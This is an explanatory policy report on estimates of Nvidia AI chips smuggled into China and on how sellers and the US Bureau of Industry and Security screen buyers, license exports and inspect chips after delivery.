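The resale calculation doesn't require an estimate of the detection rate, but it relies on other guesses. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported finding more than 70 distributors and contacted 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11.

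Epoch took the basic method from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the estimate uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers, roughly half to double the number the reporters found. Sales per dealer range from 17 chips a month, the lowest figure in the press reports, to 1,000 a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year.

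If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports instead, so Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the estimated total to about 146,000 a year.

For 2025, Epoch widened its range to 20 to 200 dealers because fewer reports gave a number. It also raised its upper bound on sales for April to July, when the United States had blocked exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips in that period, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth.

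The weakest input is sales per dealer, where the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Much of the evidence is what dealers told reporters, and dealers looking for customers have reason to exaggerate. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and likely unreliable, and expect that some listings were fake. Chips sold between dealers could also be counted twice, and large sales negotiated in private might be missed.

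### Combining the two answers

The diversion evidence gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale evidence gives about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combines them by taking a weighted average of random draws from the two simulations. It gives the diversion evidence more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

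The blend's median is 660,000, though one might expect it to be closer to 530,000 than to 700,000. Epoch AI explains that it is higher because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals. Averaging a very large draw from one with an ordinary draw from the other still gives a large result, so more of the averages are high and the median rises.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one simulation is often paired with a low draw from the other. The combined estimate's lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either calculation. The narrower interval would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of resale evidence, and both methods depend heavily on what a few newspapers found. A cautious reader might keep Epoch's median and treat 180,000 as the lower bound.

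### Why agreement with other estimates proves little

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Besides smuggling by small dealers, they modelled a route in which one to ten real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and send on at least 40% of them. They thought there was only about a one-in-five chance that this was a major route that year. They also expected their model to understate how hard smuggling is, because they had focused on how it could succeed.

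For 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The table shows the CNAS chip count in H100-equivalents, as converted by Epoch.

| Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | Uses the CNAS chip count | 159,000 |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
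| Total through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals are fairly close, given how wide the intervals are, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch also took its dealer numbers and sales range for 2024 from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports. If the *Wall Street Journal* had found 30 dealers instead of 70, all three estimates would probably have been lower.

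The same unexpected news also shifts the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Super Micro charges became public, and that one case raised it by 30%. Much of the remaining difference between ChinaTalk and Epoch comes from the mix of chips. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for more because they are more powerful. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled.

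Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis. At Epoch's Super Micro price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since not every server holds AI chips, and two countries can record the same goods differently if they travel through a third. Still, a gap this large through one country fits a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands.

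### No comparable figure for 2026

All three estimates stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, and conditions have since changed. The United States has allowed some H200 sales to China since December 2025, which should reduce demand for smuggled chips, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Prosecutors have also broken up several large smuggling operations, though others may have replaced them.

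The available evidence for 2026 shows that the trade continued, but not how large it was. Besides the Malaysian seizure, the evidence includes Chinese financing filings that describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Applying Epoch's 2025 rate to 2026 assumes that the looser rules and the arrests made no difference.

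### How much of China's computing power is at issue

Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, comparable to what the American developer xAI had. It would also be roughly a third of China's stock, with the interval ranging from about a fifth to more than half.

Smuggled chips' share of China's AI computing capacity depends on which chips are counted. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips would be 16% of that total. But the total includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. By the same figures, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the hardware inside China. The CNAS estimate covers only capacity that China acquired in 2024. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the capacity for training models and 6% of the capacity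 for running them.

The smuggling estimates all exclude rented compute, where the chips stay outside China. They also exclude sales that break the headquarters rule without any chip entering China, such as an unlicensed sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, although an enforcement officer would count those sales.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. They reflect a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. They don't show whether a smuggled chip works, or whether it is in a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

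### Nvidia's changing position

For years Nvidia disputed that many chips were being diverted. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. When prosecutors brought the Super Micro case in March 2026, a company spokesperson said instead that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia gives no service or support to diverted systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*.

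The lack of support is a handicap, because a large cluster needs constant repairs and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers from outside Nvidia can do them. This affects how much smuggled chips are worth to their users, but it is weak evidence of how many there are. Buyers seem to have accepted the handicap. Epoch found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although Grunewald and Fist, using cases reported up to early 2025, found prices not much above what legal buyers pay in the United States.

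Nvidia has also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", a remark quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch's figure of 3% of world supply roughly fits that description. But the export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and the same chips may make up a third of that.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. It was his first public acknowledgement of this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The investigation doesn't prove that it was, but it makes the flat denial of May 2025 hard to defend.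 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections.

Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no estimate of its scale. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had found no proof against Megaspeed. He said the smuggling takes place "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). That description fits most of the known cases, which involved resellers and front companies. It would not fit Megaspeed if its missing chips did go to China, because Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

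## Screening the buyer before the chips ship

Stopping a doubtful order before the sale may cost money, but nobody has to track down hardware in another country, because the seller still has the chips. The seller can refuse the order after a know-your-customer check. A BIS licensing officer can also refuse it, but only if the sale needs a licence. Until November 2026, sales to Malaysian or Thai companies usually did not need one.

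According to Avellar and Grunewald, the usual check on a buyer is mostly paperwork. The exporter collects the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compares them with the local business registry. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough check, which they rate as moderately effective.

A hypothetical order shows what such a check can reveal. A company registered two years ago in the Malaysian state of Johor wants to buy 2,000 servers, each with eight H100s, and says it will rent out the computing power. At about $30,000 each, the 16,000 chips alone would cost $480 million.

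### Identifying the buyer and its owners

The seller first collects the buyer's full legal name and registration number, the names of its directors and executives, its parent companies, and the people who ultimately own it, with the size of their shares. The seller also asks where the servers will run and what they are for. The buyer certifies that the servers are not for military use or weapons of mass destruction.

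In the Johor case, a Malaysian director owns 40% of the company and a Singapore holding company owns 60%. The Singapore registry lists only one shareholder for the holding company, a person with no known experience of data centers. The deposit comes from a Hong Kong trading company that is not named in the ownership papers.

None of this is illegal, but the seller has to ask whose money it is. If the ultimate parent is a Chinese company, the headquarters rule requires a licence, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

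The seller then compares every name it has collected with the US government's lists of restricted parties:

| List | Who is on it |
|---|---|
| Entity List | Foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence |
| Denied Persons List | People and companies that BIS has barred from taking part in exports |
| Unverified List | Foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm |
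| Military End-User List | Companies that BIS has identified as military end users |
| Treasury Department sanctions lists | Parties under American financial sanctions |

A buyer that matches no name on a list may still be a front company, because a new one won't have been listed yet. Checking its owners and directors is more useful, since they may have run a listed company before. Tracing these links by hand is slow, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest automated services, such as WireScreen, that search corporate records for them. These services can miss a well-hidden owner if their data are incomplete or out of date.

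### Comparing the order with the building

Suppose each server draws 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add 3 more. The order then needs 26 megawatts:

2,000 servers × 13 kilowatts = 26,000 kilowatts

The site's grid connection supplies 3.9 megawatts, enough for 300 servers. The other 1,700 servers contain 13,600 chips, equivalent to about 2% of all the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

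A check on the buyer's line of business would have missed this, because a company that rents out computing power needs servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as having low effectiveness. The checks can expose a property company that orders AI chips, but a better-prepared smuggler can set up or buy a front company in a plausible trade.

A facility's power capacity is harder to fake, since the utility has its own record of the connection. Avellar and Grunewald's list of documents to collect includes the facility's address but not its power capacity, which is the decisive fact in this example. Adding it would mean almost no extra work for an honest buyer.

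### Resolving the warning signs

BIS publishes guidance on "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs or a configuration unsuited to the declared location. A seller who sees a red flag must ask questions but doesn't have to refuse the order, because the buyer may have a good explanation.

The Johor company might reply that the utility will enlarge its connection next year. The seller should confirm this with the utility directly, since a buyer can forge documents, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with leases. If the utility gives a date, the seller could deliver 300 servers now and the rest when the larger connection is ready. If the buyer says instead that 1,700 servers are for a second site, the seller has to examine that site the same way.

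The Hong Kong deposit is a bigger problem because it casts doubt on the first 300 servers as well. Under BIS's guidance, a seller who can't resolve a red flag should either hold off or put all the facts to BIS in a licence application. Shipping the servers and keeping a note of the buyer's unsupported explanation would not be enough.

### What counts as knowledge

Several of the rules on end users and end uses apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the relevant fact. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

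If the seller in the example has the 3.9-megawatt figure and ships 2,000 servers anyway, prosecutors could use the figure as evidence of knowledge. A sales manager who tells the buyer to leave the figure off the form does not avoid that risk. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and its guidance gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

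It is less clear what happens to a seller who never thought to ask about power. Carelessness is different from wilful avoidance, and a company that collects few facts in the ordinary course of business will come across few red flags. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal has a similar weakness where it relies on red flags to decide which orders get a thorough check, because some red flags may emerge only during that check. A fixed list of questions for every large order would avoid this. If the list included the site's power supply, a seller could not plausibly claim to have overlooked it.

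### When a reseller stands in between

Suppose the Johor company buys from a reseller in Singapore, which bought from a distributor, which bought from the server maker. The server maker knows the distributor well but may never have heard of the final customer. Distributors routinely buy stock before they have found a customer, so an order that doesn't name the end user is not in itself suspicious.

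Nvidia and the server maker are liable for a later diversion only if they knew that the reseller intended it. The duty to investigate the end customer therefore falls more heavily on the reseller, often a small foreign firm, than on large American companies with compliance departments.

A server maker can narrow this gap by contractually requiring distributors and resellers to name each end customer before delivery and to report the serial numbers they supply. The server maker could then add up orders that one customer has spread over several resellers. A dishonest reseller could still give a false name, but the server maker can check the name on a $480 million order.

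### Buyers in the United States

Export screening does not apply when a smuggler buys chips inside the United States, as Hao Global did in Texas. The seller must still refuse the sale if it knows that the buyer intends to export the chips illegally.

Chinese ownership does not change this if the chips are for use in the United States, because the headquarters rule covers only destinations abroad. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners later sold or leased advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those deals may have been legal, because until November 2026 many sales to the region needed no licence, whoever owned the exporter.

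The best protection is for the seller to ask an American buyer the same questions it would ask the Johor company, starting with where the servers will run. A buyer that claims to be equipping a data center in Texas should be able to show a building with a suitable power connection. If the delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse, the seller should find out where the boxes are going next.

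### The licence requirement for five countries

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. It also restores the licence requirement for the wider group of countries that BIS first covered in October 2023.

The license requirement depends on the destination, so it applies regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer. A licensing officer now has to approve the Johor sale before the servers leave, and may have information that the seller lacks. If the buyer split its order among seven server makers, each would see a request for fewer than 300 servers and find that the building could run them, but BIS would receive all seven applications.

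The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that has imported servers therefore needs a licence to sell them to the company in Johor. This lets BIS review the final customer, but only if the reseller applies. An honest seller higher up the chain can help by refusing to supply resellers that have no licence for their onward sales.

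No licence is needed under the five-country requirement if the end user, or the company that finally receives the goods, is a qualifying company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its own data center in Johor. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction to BIS.

The exclusion presumably exists because American companies are easier to investigate and have more to lose. But the businesses in the Texas and Florida cases were American too, and one of them has admitted smuggling. If a front company qualified, BIS would learn of the sale from the report, without a chance to refuse it. The exclusion therefore depends on how well the seller checks who owns the American company.

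Smugglers could also declare a destination country that is not on BIS's lists. If the seller checked the destination, an order for 2,000 servers would stand out more in a country with few data centers than in Malaysia.

### Licensed sales to China

For some chips the declared destination can now be China itself. The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 is open only to chips that fall below the TPP ceiling and also have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter has to meet a list of conditions:

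| Condition | Who provides the evidence | What it tells BIS about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of the model to China and Macau stay within 50% of the computing power shipped to US customers | Exporter | Nothing |
| The sale does not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them | Exporter | Nothing |
| An independent American laboratory tests every shipment | Laboratory | Nothing |
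| The chips are not for military or weapons use, or for restricted parties | Exporter | Whether the exporter has found a prohibited user |
| The recipient screens anyone who will use the chips remotely | Recipient, through the exporter | How the recipient says it checks its own customers |
| The exporter lists intended remote users from China and seven other places | Recipient, through the exporter | Names that BIS can investigate |
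| The recipient keeps the chips physically secure | Exporter | How the site protects the hardware |

The volume cap limits total shipments to China and Macau to half of total shipments to American customers, counted from when the model first went on sale in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. Because sales from earlier years count, the cap is looser than one set at half of current American sales.

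The laboratory must have no stake in the deal. It tests the chips, or a sample from each batch, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. Testing would catch an exporter who shipped a stronger chip with paperwork for an H200, but it can't show where the chips go afterwards.

Most of what BIS learns about the buyer comes originally from the buyer. The rule commits BIS to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, so the value of the conditions depends heavily on how often and how well it does so.

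#### An approved company with an empty office

By November 2026, BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, including Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, according to people who spoke to the *New York Times*. Another was New Matrix, which BIS approved to build H200s into servers. Its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of their *New York Times* report. The building's directory did not list the company.

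New Matrix was 17 months old. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the report, adds that Chinese corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners, through other companies, to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List since 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

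A business can register in one place and work in another, so an empty registered office does not prove that a company is a front. But a company that assembles servers needs a workshop, and a licensing officer could have asked for the workshop's address and for evidence that it was in use. The ownership links are more worrying. The reporters traced New Matrix to a listed firm by searching for its owners in Chinese corporate records, though a search for the company's own name might well have found nothing.

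It was the second such case. In September the *New York Times* had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. In response to the November report, BIS said it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. Nvidia said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and that China had strictly limited H200 imports.

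These reports suggest that two applicants passed a government review despite signs of trouble that outsiders could find by visiting an address or, in New Matrix's case, reading a corporate register. This matters for the five-country requirement too, because the same agency will examine those applications. The reports do not show that any chips were diverted.

Careful screening also does little good if senior officials override it. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The report does not establish what the objections were or whether they were sound.

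That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the broader accusation that Nvidia had sold, with Commerce Department approval, at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). Approved sales to approved companies are not diversion. A link to the military is also a looser test than the EAR's definition of a military end user, so the number alone does not show that BIS broke its own rules, though it does show how much depends on how officials interpret that definition.

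### Criticism of Nvidia's own checks

In May 2025, Jensen Huang denied that there was evidence of diversion and said that Nvidia's buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) compares this remark with Huang's Senate testimony and argues that Nvidia built its business on selling to anyone, without needing to know where its chips ended up.

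*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October 2026 that US officials had also highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. The criticism is not a legal finding, and Nvidia maintains that it has complied with the export rules. The Megaspeed affair gives the criticism some support, since two of the data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

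After the New Matrix report, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, was concerned that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed" to enforce the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

Nvidia's defence and its critics' complaint can both be true. If the law requires a supplier to investigate mainly when it sees a red flag, a supplier that sells through several layers of other companies can follow the law and still know little about its final users. A clearer duty to identify the end customer of every large order would change that, whereas punishing Nvidia would not unless prosecutors could prove knowledge.

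### Cost, delay and lost sales

Making thorough checks compulsory would add to sellers' costs. BIS expected the January rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Finding out who owns the Johor company would take far longer.

Still, the cost is small compared with the value of the orders that matter most. If investigating the Johor company cost $100,000, that would be about 0.02% of the value of its chips. For a single server with eight H100s, the same investigation would cost more than 40% of the chips' value. It therefore makes sense to require the full check only above a certain number of chips, counting everything a customer has bought over 12 months so that buyers can't avoid it by splitting an order. Small consignments like those C4ADS found in trade records, which averaged about nine chips, would mostly escape the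 check.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters upload a report on each customer that crosses such a threshold to a BIS website. Independent auditors or screening services would write the reports, but BIS would first need a system to accredit them. Exporters who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to hide that a customer has crossed the threshold, so the website would compare the reports with licences and shipping records. The comparison would work better for exports from the United States than for servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, which need no American export filing.

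Delay is a stronger objection, at least to licensing. A data center operator that has rented a building and paid for a power connection loses money while BIS considers an application. Under the November rule, a Malaysian operator has to wait, while an American competitor in the same town can receive its servers without a licence. Avellar and Grunewald also say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for the work it already does. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not completely close the gap.

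Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments on the November rule. Industry protests have had an effect before, as part of the background to the May 2025 decision not to enforce the diffusion framework.

One objection to strict controls is that they lose sales by pushing foreign customers towards other suppliers. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns policymakers not to jeopardize American companies' advantage in the global chip market in a misguided attempt to hold China back. It notes that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May 2026, although the administration had approved sales to ten of them.

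That example is weak evidence about the cost of screening, because the Chinese government was the obstacle to sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first H200s arrived in August, most of the chips the United States allowed each buyer to purchase still had to stay outside mainland China. Lighter American checks would not have increased sales there.

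The risk of losing sales is more realistic in Southeast Asia, since an honest Malaysian company that waits months for a licence may buy elsewhere. But the buyers most likely to fail a good check are those who can't explain where their money comes from or can't power the servers, and the controls exist to prevent sales to them. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it will sell the chips to another customer anyway.

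On balance, the case for compulsory checks on large orders is strong, and most objections concern how BIS carries them out. BIS could reduce the delay by approving deliveries in stages that match a site's power supply. The Johor company would get its first 300 servers once it had explained the deposit, and someone could visit to confirm they were running before the next batch shipped.

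## Inspecting the chips after delivery

Suppose the Johor company explains its Hong Kong deposit, and the seller delivers the first 300 servers, which hold 2,400 H100s. Six months later, the servers could be running in Johor, sitting in a warehouse or on their way to Shenzhen. The checks before the sale can't show which, so someone has to inspect the servers.

BIS calls such a check a post-shipment verification. These and the checks it makes before goods leave are together known as end-use checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to do them for AI chips, and rate how reliably each would detect a violation. The table lists four, with the cheapest first:

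| Method | Who can carry it out | Records needed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping and warehouse records | BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's compliance staff | Licence, invoice, export filing, carrier's tracking data, warehouse receipts | Low |
| Live video directed by the inspector | BIS or an accredited auditor, with the site's staff holding the camera | Inventory with serial numbers, map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs | Medium |
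| Short-notice return of chosen chips | BIS or an accredited auditor chooses; embassy or consulate staff receive | A registry of serial numbers and owners | High |
| Site visit | BIS or an accredited auditor | The same as for live video | High |

A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer linked to a state would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could evade a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could evade one rated "low". The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods, for instance by hiding some chips and counting how often inspectors noticed. The accredited auditors do not exist yet.

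### Tracing the records

The inspector picks some chips at random and traces them through the paperwork. The purchase order, invoice, end-use statement, exporter's electronic filing and any licence should agree on the buyer, quantity and destination. The inspector then checks that the chips moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the document that travels with a shipment) and the warehouse's receiving report. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

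An inspector can find some discrepancies from records alone, for example if 300 servers left Taiwan but the warehouse in Johor logged 260. But people can forge documents, and some documents contain only the buyer's promises. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing export compliance, points out that buyers describe themselves in end-use certificates, and that a buyer who plans to divert goods won't admit it there. A carrier's log is usually better evidence than anything the buyer wrote. Even complete and honest delivery records don't show what happened to the servers after they arrived.

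### Live video

For a video inspection, the Johor company first sends the inspector its inventory, rack map and receiving logs. Its staff then walk through the site with a camera while the inspector, who may be in Washington, directs them. They show the outside of the building, go to the racks the inspector names, open some of the servers and show the serial numbers on camera. Afterwards the inspector compares what the camera showed with the export records.

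Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so an inspector working over live video has to give instructions the staff could not have prepared for. Staff might have to hold up a code they have only just received, or turn into an aisle that nobody had mentioned. The camera can also cryptographically sign the time and location of its footage, and a forger would have to imitate that signature without interrupting the stream.

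Fixed cameras are an alternative, also rated medium. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one is recorded by another. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras, but its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip inspector could make a similar mistake by confirming that a company has every server it declared, while missing servers that it bought through a front company and that went to China.

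### Calling chips in

Instead of visiting the chips, BIS could draw a few serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established courier such as DHL or FedEx. Staff there would compare each chip with the records and send it back. If a chip failed to arrive on time, BIS would investigate or visit.

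This should not disrupt an honest owner much, since data centers already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Johor company would replace about 11 of its 2,400 chips each year anyway. BIS could lend a replacement while the chip was away.

Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but cheating is still possible. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) notes that advanced chips can usually fit in a shoebox. A smuggler could fly one from Shenzhen to Malaysia overnight and hand it to a courier there. Doing this for 30 chips from 30 different servers would be much harder, especially if they now belonged to someone else, so BIS should ask for several chips at a time.

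Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to recognize a replica, or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting the programme in only a few risky places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. No one has yet used this method to enforce export controls, so its "high" rating is less certain than the one for site visits.

### Visiting the site

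Before a visit, the company sends the same documents as for a video inspection, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The credentials matter because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection staged with dummy servers.

On arrival the inspectors check those credentials and count the servers. They compare a random sample of serial numbers with the numbers reported to BIS, look for labels that someone has moved, and test whether the equipment works. They take photographs that record the time and place, and write a report that BIS can use when the company next applies for a licence.

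Inspections need a cryptographic test, since a dummy with the right sticker would pass every other check. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, which it can use when switched on to answer a challenge that a copy could not. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming with the cryptographic test. A "high" rating seems justified for a visit that includes this test, but not for one in which officials only read labels.

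Chips in storage are harder to assess because they may be waiting for either a power connection or shipment to China. According to the Office of Senator Cotton (2025), American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center in the Megaspeed case. An inspector can open a few boxes and have a server plugged in, but should also return to check whether the remaining chips were installed.

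Return visits matter for installed chips too. Grunewald and Fist recount a case, first reported by The Information, in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker temporarily housed the chips in rented data center space in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect, and some weeks later they went to China. Tom's Hardware mentions other schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. Unannounced visits at irregular intervals would make both schemes riskier, and location checks based on signal delay could help cover the time between visits.

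### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to examine all 2,400 chips in Johor. If the sample is random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

Suppose 10% of the chips are gone and the inspector checks 30. Each check has a 0.9 chance of finding a chip in its place, so the chance that all 30 are in place is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap about 96% of the time. Smaller losses need far more checks:

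| Share missing | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The number of chips at the site makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the number checked. Thirty checks would work almost as well for the 16,000 chips in the Johor company's full order as for the first 2,400.

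Whether a 1% loss is worth looking for depends on the total number of chips. Among a million chips it would be 10,000, but in Johor it would be 24, or three servers, and an inspector might reasonably spend the time at another site.

Smugglers tend to move whole servers, so inspectors also have to spread their checks across many servers. An inspector who tests 30 chips in four servers learns little more than one who tests a single chip in each of the four. A better method is to pick 30 servers at random and test one chip in each. If a chip is missing, the inspector still has to find out why. It may have failed and gone back to the manufacturer, which should have a record of the return.

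This arithmetic doesn't hold if the company being inspected chooses the sample. With 240 chips missing, the Johor company still has 2,160 to show, and if its staff decide which racks to open, the inspector could make 300 checks and find nothing wrong. A random draw from the company's own inventory list has the same problem if the company left the missing chips off it. The list has to come from someone else, such as the server maker.

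The calculation also assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. Suppose 10% of the servers are missing, but nine-tenths of those have been replaced by dummies with convincing serial numbers. An inspector who checks only the numbers will see a loss of 1%, and the chance of finding a gap in 30 checks falls from 96% to 26%. If dummies replace all the missing servers, the chance is zero for any number of checks. According to Wccftech, citing a report in The Information, users in China had purportedly forged server serial numbers. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers in the region.

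### What BIS does, and where it can go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 took place before a licence decision. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald thinks very few were probably routine checks on AI chips.

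Export control officers posted at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), so each would have made about 135 checks in the year. By July 2026 the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas. In his testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for enough money to post 65. According to Grunewald, a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where many of the known diversion routes run, though the recent hiring may have changed that.

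The department's internal watchdog explains how a check works in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which it published in May and which concerns exports to Russia and Belarus:

1. A specialist searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for a risky shipment.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the American embassy.
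3. An officer visits the user and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor decides.
5. If the result was bad, BIS puts the company on a watch list and may open an investigation.

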